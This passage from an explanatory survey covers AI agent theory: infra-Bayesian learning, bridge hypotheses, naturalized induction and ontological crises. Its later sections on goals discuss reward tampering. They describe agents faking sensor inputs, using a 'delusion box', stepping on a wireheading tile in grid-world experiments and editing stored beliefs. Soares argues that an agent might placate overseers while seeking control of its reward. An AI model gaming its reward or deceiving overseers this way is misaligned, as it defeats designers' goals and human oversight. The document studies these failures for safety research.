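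The agent can now bet on the regular bits, winning 1 if right and losing 20 if wrong. Under hypothesis B, a bet has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so a Bayesian agent that trusts B declines every time. The agent had a hypothesis that was always right about these bits, but dropped it because it predicted the others poorly. Full Solomonoff induction would also consider a program that combined the rule with the rough model, though even then it can fail on selected bits. A predictor with limited room may have to leave out the combined program.

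An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify only the rule and allow any distribution over the irregular bits, so those bits count neither for nor against it. Betting has a worst-case value of 1 per pair under this hypothesis, so an agent that learns to match that value will earn about 1 per pair, whatever produces the rest of the sequence.

### Keeping to a plan after an observation

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon a good plan as soon as it learns something. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets $1. If not, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, and wins $1 if it correctly guesses red or black. The table gives the agent's expected winnings for the two most extreme urns.

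| | 60 black, no yellow | No black, 60 yellow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to guess red, judged before the draw | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Plan to guess black, judged before the draw | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Guess red, after Bayes' rule for each urn | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Guess black, after Bayes' rule for each urn | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Before the draw, the agent should plan to guess black, which guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. If it then applies Bayes' rule to each urn separately, it changes its mind when it learns that the ball isn't yellow, because the urn with no black balls now looks like the worst case for black. The agent no longer takes into account that this urn would have been a good one to face, since most of its balls were yellow and would have paid $1 without a guess.

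The infra-Bayesian update rule prevents such reversals, a property known as dynamic consistency. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a finite version. Each distribution μ in the set carries a scale factor λ and a constant b, and values a plan with total reward f at

λ · E[f] + b.

When the agent observes an event, it restricts μ to the outcomes that are still possible. It then adds to b the reward it expected under μ from the outcomes now ruled out, and rescales the whole set. In the urn without black balls, the rule adds 2/3 for the yellow balls, so guessing black is worth 0 + 2/3 there, and the agent keeps to its plan. If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

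The agent's choice now depends partly on rewards it would have received in situations that did not occur. An agent that ignores those rewards will depart from plans it had good reason to make.

### What such an agent can learn

The guarantees concern regret, which compares the agent with the value V of a true hypothesis. After T rounds,

regret = T · V − the expected total reward.

A hypothesis counts as true if nature always stays within its credal sets, so several can be true at once, some more informative than others. If regret against each true hypothesis grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward eventually matches or exceeds the highest value that any true hypothesis in its class guarantees. This still requires a form of realizability, but a much weaker one, because a true hypothesis may leave most of the world undescribed.

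Appel and Kosoy reduce the problem of acting well to one of estimation. Their estimator is a prediction market, which they took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's predictions fall outside that hypothesis's credal sets. The rules keep the bettors' total wealth constant. If the market kept making large errors, the bettor for a true hypothesis would end up with more than that total, which is impossible. With a million hypotheses, there is a 99 per cent probability that the market's total error stays below about 19, however long the agent runs. The error is measured by a squared distance between the market's predictions and the sets allowed by a true hypothesis. This bound is close to the corresponding one for Bayesian prediction.

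The market also needs a pessimistic bettor. Suppose a true hypothesis implies a reward of at least 0.7 from some action, and the action always yields 0.8. If the market keeps predicting 0.9, its predictions are consistent with the hypothesis but always too high. The pessimist profits from such overestimates, which forces the market to correct them.

With this estimator, Appel and Kosoy almost completely characterized which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. For agents that move among a finite number of states in repeated episodes, they lowered the known bound on regret from T^(2/3) to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million episodes, leaving constants aside, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000. But their algorithms are not efficient, so an agent without enough computing power to model its world may also be unable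 to run them.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a case that an efficient algorithm can handle. Actions and outcomes are points inside balls of any dimension, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the action and the average outcome must satisfy, and an adversary may choose any outcomes consistent with those equations.

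The algorithm keeps a region of combinations of action and average outcome that there is reason to think possible. It scores each action by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the region count for less, and repeats the action with the best score. When the average outcome is too far outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region and chooses again. It can do this only about log T times, and between enlargements the reward stays close to what the true hypothesis guarantees. The algorithm doesn't need to learn about harmful outcomes that the adversary could choose but doesn't.

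Its regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve it to √T.

The definition of efficiency requires a reasonable running time and regret that grows no faster than T raised to a fixed power below 1. Without the limit on regret, a slow learner could count as efficient by postponing each long calculation until enough data had arrived to make the calculation short in comparison. A guarantee of eventual success is therefore of little use to an agent with limited computing power.

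Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes lie in a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out an efficient algorithm. The probabilities of a finite list of events naturally form a simplex, so this case is ordinary. Some slightly more complicated sets of actions or equations also make the problem NP-hard. In these cases, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also describe a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

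### The cost of assuming the worst

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. In one experiment, the agent chose between two levers, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Safe worlds had no other outcomes, but in risky worlds the better lever sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities to work out which lever was better, but it did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in the table started with a definite probability of risk and always took the action that looked best.

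| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without a correct estimate of the risk. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a median regret of 39.6, the loss from pulling the worse lever 99 times. The Bayesian agent with the right prior lost almost nothing.

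The contrast in risky worlds depends on the Bayesian agent being almost certain of safety. The figures imply that the trap goes off about once in 100 pulls, for an average loss of 10 per pull. A Bayesian agent that knew which lever was better would therefore avoid that lever if it gave risky worlds a probability above about 4 per cent. The experiment supports worst-case reasoning where a designer might badly underestimate a danger, but a moderately cautious prior would also have worked here.

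A pessimistic agent is guaranteed less reward when its hypotheses leave more open. A hypothesis that allows any outcome guarantees no reward, so if it is the only true one in the class, the regret guarantee is empty. The guarantee also offers little protection against traps. A hypothesis must cover every way the environment might behave in any round, so in a world with a fatal action, a true hypothesis has to allow for the aftermath from the start. If no action earns any reward after the fatal one, the worst-case reward for every action is zero, and an agent that destroys itself at once has no regret. Appel and Kosoy avoid this problem in the episodic setting by having each episode start afresh.

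The theory is also far from practical use. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles a finite number of outcomes and a small number of hypotheses, and its choices have no effect on later situations. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm covers one linear family of problems. Both handle a far narrower range of environments than Hutter designed AIXI for.

Wyeth doubts that anyone will find a proper theory of probabilities for calculations, because it would have to involve much of computational complexity theory. Infra-Bayesianism seems more promising to Wyeth, since its goal is to find algorithms with provably good properties, without assigning a probability to every unfinished calculation. But a collection of such algorithms may not describe a very capable agent, because that agent could find better ones than its designers did. Wyeth also thinks the critics of AIXI set a very high standard when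 they ask for a theory of agents with limited computing power. A complete theory would amount to finding the best program for a given computer, and even an approximate one would seem to solve the problem of building AI in practice.

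## From predicting observations to knowing and valuing the world

Solomonoff induction scores a hypothesis only by the observations it predicts. Those observations depend on what happens in the world and on the agent's place in it, and a program can predict them correctly without representing the two separately. This doesn't matter for forecasting, but an agent that wants to protect its hardware, or to change things its sensors can't detect, needs beliefs about the world and about its own position in it.

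### Bridge hypotheses

A physical theory describes particles or fields, but an agent receives data in a different format, such as patches of colour. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, which Bensinger wrote from Yudkowsky's notes, uses the term "bridge hypothesis" for a claim about which physical states correspond to which observations. The agent can revise this claim like any other belief.

Suppose a computer is in a workshop where a lamp flashes and a motor runs constantly. A camera facing the lamp sets the voltage in memory cell 17, and a microphone next to the motor sets the voltage in cell 42. The agent observes only the contents of one cell.

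| Bridge hypothesis | Predicted observations |
|---|---|
| Cell 17, where high voltage means 1 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| Cell 17, where high voltage means 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Cell 42, where high voltage means 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

The physics is the same in every row. If the computer has 256 cells, choosing one takes 8 bits, and choosing whether high voltage means 1 or 0 takes one more. Suppose a technician replaces the camera with a heat sensor. The lamp stays warm between flashes, so cell 17 contains only 1s from then on. An agent that can revise its bridge hypothesis can infer that the sensor has changed, but one that is certain cell 17 shows whether the lamp is lit has to conclude that the lamp no longer goes out.

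AIXI can learn some facts of this kind. If it holds a magnifying glass at a certain distance from its camera, the room appears upside down. Objects still fall to the floor, so the simplest explanation is that the glass affects the view and not the room. AIXI can therefore model a sensor as part of its environment.

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* also describes how complexity can move between the physics and the bridge. An imaginary agent called Cai is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid of black, white and gray tiles. It sees the tiles to its south, west, north and east as four colours, and has had four views so far:

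| View | South | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan | yellow | yellow | magenta |
| 2 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 3 | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta |
| 4 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |

One hypothesis has a simple bridge, in which black always looks cyan, white always looks yellow and gray always looks magenta. To explain the cyan in the north, it needs several physical laws with exceptions. A second hypothesis has a single physical law, that neighbouring gray and white tiles exchange shades, but its bridge makes an exception for a gray tile in the north, which looks cyan. Both hypotheses fit all four views. For the fifth view, the first predicts yellow in the west and the second predicts magenta.

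A prior therefore has to weigh complexity in the bridge against complexity in the physics. If the penalty for complicated bridges is too small, an agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some experience. If the penalty is too large, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward", partly because nobody knows the right relative penalty. Designers can't avoid the problem by fixing the bridge in advance, because they don't know for certain how an agent's percepts arise from physics, and the agent's hardware may change.

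### The cost of starting from the agent's point of view

The programs in Solomonoff induction arguably already contain bridges, and a bridge that takes 1,000 bits to describe adds at most 1,000 bits to the predictor's total loss. However, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) argues that the same complexity can cause practical learners much greater loss. For example, an agent that must find a 20-bit password by trial and error may need about a million attempts.

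Their second answer also applies to AIXI. Suppose someone throws a towel over an agent's camera for the first time. "All pixels are black" is a simple event in terms of the agent's percepts, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change at that moment is only slightly longer than one in which they don't. If the exception takes 15 extra bits, it starts with 1/32,768 of the weight of the ordinary hypothesis, and no earlier observation counts against it. In terms of physics, however, the camera isn't special, so a hypothesis about the world that included this exception would also have to specify which object the camera was. If that took another 150 bits, the exception would have negligible weight.

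An agent that takes its own viewpoint as given also has no use for theories of its origin. People accept the theory of evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and they use it to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. AIXI could learn about the bacteria, but it treats its own existence as a starting assumption that needs no explanation.

### Three open questions

Naturalized induction would avoid these problems by starting with the world and finding the agent in it. Soares identifies three questions such a theory must answer.

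The theory must specify which worlds the agent should consider. Almost none of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture would contain a given agent. Keeping only those that do seems natural, but it requires defining what it means for a program to contain an algorithm, which is hard. The set of possible worlds should also include the real one, even if current physics is wrong. The Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but scientists once had similar confidence in Newton's laws.

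A theory of embedded agents must also specify how to score them. Solomonoff's predictor cannot affect its data, so its log loss fairly measures what it has learned. An embedded agent could reduce its loss to almost nothing by covering its camera, and could increase it by building a sensor that revealed something new. Judging the agent's actions is harder still, because the score depends on what it could have done instead. If the agent and its world are deterministic, it is unclear what would happen if the agent did something it does not in fact do.

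Finally, the theory needs a prior that favours simple worlds, but defining simplicity for "possible realities" may be much harder than counting the bits in a program.

Soares expects any complete answers to be uncomputable. He thinks they would still be worth having, as a standard for judging practical designs.

### Wei Dai and Yudkowsky on whether agents need bridges

In an online discussion in 2014, Wei Dai suggested that the problem Bensinger described might already be solved. Dai had devised updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a complete rule for turning inputs into outputs by asking what would happen in all the universes it cares about if its algorithm followed that rule. The agent does this instead of first updating its beliefs on what it sees and then choosing an action.

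Dai argued that mathematical facts have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, so no computer that searches for a counterexample will find one. What an algorithm outputs is also a mathematical fact. An agent can therefore ask what would follow in each universe if its algorithm gave output X for input Y, without any special hypotheses about its own experiences. It may be unsure which physical objects run its algorithm, but Dai thought this was the same general problem as being unsure whether some computer is really searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem.

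A UDT agent would also have a reason to avoid the anvil. Another participant explained that such an agent would look through its model of each universe for things that depend on its output. If the anvil fell, fewer things would depend on its output, so the agent would have fewer ways to get what it wanted.

Yudkowsky replied that UDT might settle one aspect of the bridge problem but left most of it open. It does not supply a prior over universes, a method for recognising one's own algorithm in a universe made of atoms, or a way to reason about a world too large to simulate. It also relies on a component that can work out the consequences of mathematical statements, and nobody has built one. Dai answered that reducing a problem to another that researchers have to solve anyway counts as solving it, but Yudkowsky did not use "solved" that way.

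They also disagreed about new sensors. Dai proposed that a preprocessor could convert the agent's input into any fixed digital format, and asked why the agent would need to handle anything else. Yudkowsky asked how the agent should revise its rule after someone added a sensor. It could treat its upgraded self as a successor, but that would raise the unsolved difficulties of trusting a successor that reasons by proof. He preferred an agent that could decide to treat any event in its memory as an observation.

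Dai's argument removes the need for a separate list of rules about experience. But asking which physical processes run the agent's algorithm is another form of Soares's first question, and UDT alone gives no method for answering it.

### Searching the world for one's own program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel proposed in 2021, includes such a method. Each hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs. It describes the world from no one's point of view and can use its own physical vocabulary, such as atoms or quantum fields.

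A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. It compares what the physical world would be like if a program returned 0 and if it returned 1. If the two worlds look the same, there is no evidence that anything is running the program. If they are completely different, the universe must be running it. Suppose a light would be red with probability 0.9 if the program returned 0, and with probability 0.2 if it returned 1. The gap is 0.7, so the universe is running the program with probability at least 0.7.

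The comparison requires real uncertainty about the program's output, so the theory uses infra-Bayesian sets of distributions. With ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply that nearly every program is always running.

The agent knows its own source code, so it can search for itself in the world a hypothesis describes. Kosoy gives the example of a red room in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). The agent's program takes a history of observations as input and returns an action. The hypothesis may imply that the physical world would look different if the program, given a red room as its latest input, raised the left hand instead of the right. In that case, the universe is running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent can compare this prediction with what it sees. It needs no separate bridge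 hypothesis, and covering its camera with a towel gives it no reason to expect new laws of physics.

Someone could also run the agent's program on an invented history. An agent that took such cases into account could never trust its memory, so it could never be sure of learning anything. Kosoy and Appel therefore have the agent treat an action as its own only if the universe has also run the agent's program on every earlier step of the history. Otherwise the agent treats the action as an outside event.

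In this theory, it matters whether a universe runs the program on a given input, but not how many copies run it. Some computers do every calculation twice to guard against errors, and Kosoy sees no clear point at which one such machine becomes two agents.

The theory gives at least a partial answer to each of Soares's questions. The relevant worlds are those that run the agent's program, and the agent's score is the expected loss of its policy. The prior should favour simple hypotheses, but Kosoy and Appel did not define it explicitly or prove that the agent learns. Kosoy told Filan that some simple guarantees should be provable. For example, if the agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in without incurring any loss, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still considered it the best guess about naturalized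 induction, but had made little progress on its open problems.

Yudkowsky's question about new sensors is only partly answered. If a heat sensor replaces the camera, the hypothesis can describe this as an ordinary physical change that gives the agent's program different inputs. But the set of possible inputs is fixed, so a sensor that delivered a new kind of data would require a new program.

### When the goal is an input

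The distinction between world and percepts matters even more for goals. Soares imagines an agent that receives a video stream and gets a reward whenever smiling human faces appear in it. Its designers want people to be happy, but a highly capable agent would probably put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there.

Better cameras would not remove the agent's incentive to fool them. The agent would build a Potemkin village, the easiest fake that satisfied the sensors, unless doing what the designers wanted was easier still. The designers can't easily be sure that it is, because a search can find methods nobody thought of. In a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, an evolutionary search for a circuit that oscillated found one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio antenna, picking up oscillations from nearby computers and amplifying them.

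Ring and Orseau let an agent set its own inputs with a device called the delusion box. It sits between the environment and the agent's sensors and runs any program the agent gives it. They considered what four types of agent would do with it.

| What the agent seeks | What the box can supply | Does the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A reward of 1 at every step | Yes |
| Observations showing that it has reached a goal | The same observations, faked | Yes |
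| Correct predictions of its next observation | An endless predictable sequence | Yes |
| Observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Only output from a program it wrote itself | Not consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, they calculated how confident it must be that the box exists. Let P be this probability, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, because it gives a reward of 1 whenever it exists. Not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

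P > 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, it needs to be only two-thirds certain.

A goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because it prefers to reach its goal sooner. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of success halves with every step of delay. If faking the evidence takes three steps and actually reaching the goal takes ten, the box is worth using once its probability exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128.

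The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their real observations, so they can no longer observe the world. But the reward-seeking agent can change just its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact.

Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, because only it stays interested in the world outside the delusion box. Their arguments are informal, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment. The agent would also be of limited use to anyone who wanted something other than knowledge.

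*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) tested a computable approximation of AIXI in small grid worlds. The agent could look for a tile that dispensed rewards, or step on a blue tile that set every later reward to about 10^16. Agents that planned only a short way ahead sometimes failed to step on the blue tile, but those that planned far enough ahead did so consistently. Other versions of the blue tile changed the reward function or made every place look like a source of reward, and the agent used those too. Because 10^16 is far more than the agent could earn from the dispensing tile, the first test is little evidence of what it would do for a small gain.

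### Finding diamonds in a program

One solution is to give the agent a goal about the world itself. To separate this from the problem of deciding what people value, Soares chooses a goal that seems easy to define. The agent should make as much diamond as possible, and its score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time.

To apply this definition, someone has to count the carbon atoms in the agent's model of the world. In Solomonoff induction, the model is a program that prints the right percepts, and nothing requires the program to contain a list of atoms. Suppose three programs predict everything that the agent has observed:

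- The first stores a list of atoms, with the element and bonds of each. A simple rule can count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours.
- The second stores the same list in a scrambled form and unscrambles each entry when it needs it. The rule finds nothing that looks like carbon, or counts the wrong entries.
- The third stores the values of a quantum field at many points. Atoms are patterns in these values, and no entry stands for an atom.

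No observation can favour the first program, and the shortest one might be the hardest to interpret.

The programs could also differ in how much diamond exists. Suppose one models a sealed vault as containing a diamond and another models it as containing glass. If nobody ever opens the vault and its contents affect nothing that the agent observes, both programs predict the same percepts forever. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn what is in the vault, even though the agent's score depends on the contents.

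Soares uses the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding a goal's objects in a model of the world. An ontology here is the set of things that exist according to a model. He thinks it plausible that any detailed model of our world would have some structure that roughly corresponds to atoms, but the match may be complicated and have many borderline cases.

### When the agent's physics changes

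The agent faces this task again whenever it adopts a better theory. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms as basic objects, and the goal would then no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

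He proposes a way to translate the goal. Suppose that both the old and the new model have a finite number of states. Let φ turn each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and let ψ do the reverse. A good translation should let either model do the other's work. If T₀ and T₁ give the effects of an action in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ give the observations in each state, then we want

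T₁ ≈ ψT₀φ, T₀ ≈ φT₁ψ, A₁ ≈ A₀φ and A₀ ≈ A₁ψ.

The first of these is that translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of the action there and translating the result back should give the new model's prediction. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimize the total Kullback–Leibler divergence.

De Blanc tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The second row below shows the best translation from ten runs of a search program, the third shows the resulting values for the agent's goal, and the last shows the result of applying the same translation to a different goal.

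| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was the third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Most people would expect the result for the right-hand end. This case is easy because the end looks different from the cells next to it. The middle cells all look alike, so if the goal had been the third cell, it would be less obvious that the agent should now go to the fourth.

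De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same. He mainly hoped to get others to work on the problem, which Soares still considered open in 2015.

### Valuing computations

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel avoid defining the agent's losses in terms of physical states, because every hypothesis would then need a rule for finding diamonds among its fields or particles. That rule would be another bridge, with the same faults as the first kind. For example, an agent might take seriously the idea that a physical constant doubles when all paperclips are red.

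One alternative is to let the agent value only computations. A diamond-maximising agent would then want the universe to run the computations that make up a model of physics with many diamonds. Every hypothesis includes beliefs about which programs are running, so the goal keeps its meaning when the agent's model of physics changes.

But a simulated diamond is then worth as much as a real one. Kosoy accepts this and told Filan that it might even be liberating, because it would no longer matter whether our own world was a simulation. Designers would still have to choose a model of physics in which to define a diamond.

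A stranger consequence is the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse for the agent, so the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome. The principle follows from the bridge transform, which can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might still reveal it. An agent that prepares for the worst case would always assume that a program it disliked was running, so it could do nothing about it. It therefore cannot want the universe to stop running a program that amounts to a person suffering.

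Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the theory may contain a mistake, or that we should accept the principle anyway. Kosoy later called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

### Whether better rewards or utility functions are enough

Defenders of AIXI reply more simply that designers can choose the rewards carefully. The specialist who answered Bensinger granted that AIXI might learn to tamper with its reward signal, as people do with drugs, but expected supervision to work here too. If designers punished early attempts, AIXI might conclude that tampering was bad for it and never test that conclusion.

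Soares answers that punishment works only while the agent believes that people control the reward. A sufficiently capable agent would keep them satisfied while it looked for a way to take control permanently. The specialist's approach could succeed for a long time, but only while the agent overestimates how much reward it would lose by tampering.

Another reply is to replace the reward signal with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and percepts. In principle, such a function could produce any behaviour by assigning 1 to histories in which the agent behaved that way and 0 to all others, but it is difficult to write. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent already has a utility function over its history of observations, and it uses the delusion box. Designers could assign 0 to every history in which the agent programs the box, but only if they could recognise every form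 of tampering from the record. If the agent moves its arm and then sees smiling faces, they may not be able to tell from the history whether it told a joke or held up a photograph of smiling faces.

Hibbard gives a stronger reply in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent learns a model of its environment from its history and applies its utility function to the state of the environment in that model. An agent that wants people to be happy can then predict that a photograph would change its percepts without making anyone happier.

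Majha and colleagues object that such an agent could tamper with its beliefs. They imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for believing that a room is clean. The robot has no reason to close its eyes, since that wouldn't change its belief about the dirt. But if the belief is a number in its memory, the robot could change that number.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on exactly what the robot maximises. Suppose a clean result scores 10 and the effort of cleaning subtracts 1.

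| What determines the robot's score | Clean the room | Cover the camera | Edit the stored belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its future pictures show dirt | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Whether it will believe that there is dirt | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Whether its present model predicts that there will be dirt | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The objection applies to the second row. Hibbard's agent can avoid it by judging each plan with its current model and utility function, as in the third row. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent refuses to change its goal for a similar reason.

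The third row still requires someone to identify dirt in the robot's model. *Model-based Utility Functions* acknowledges that designers must make assumptions about the environment. If they know it contains certain kinds of objects, they can write descriptions that match those objects in the model the agent learns. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard adds that the model must be accurate, but doesn't consider this a special weakness, because any agent with a bad model will have simpler problems. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

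That is true of errors that lead to wrong predictions, but a model can predict every percept correctly and still store its atoms in a form that no description matches, or be wrong about the contents of a sealed vault. Bensinger also worried that an agent might treat its camera's picture as the world and believe that editing the picture creates real paperclips. Hibbard's approach is most convincing when designers write the model themselves, or at least know its vocabulary. Solomonoff induction guarantees neither, because it selects programs by their length and their predictions.
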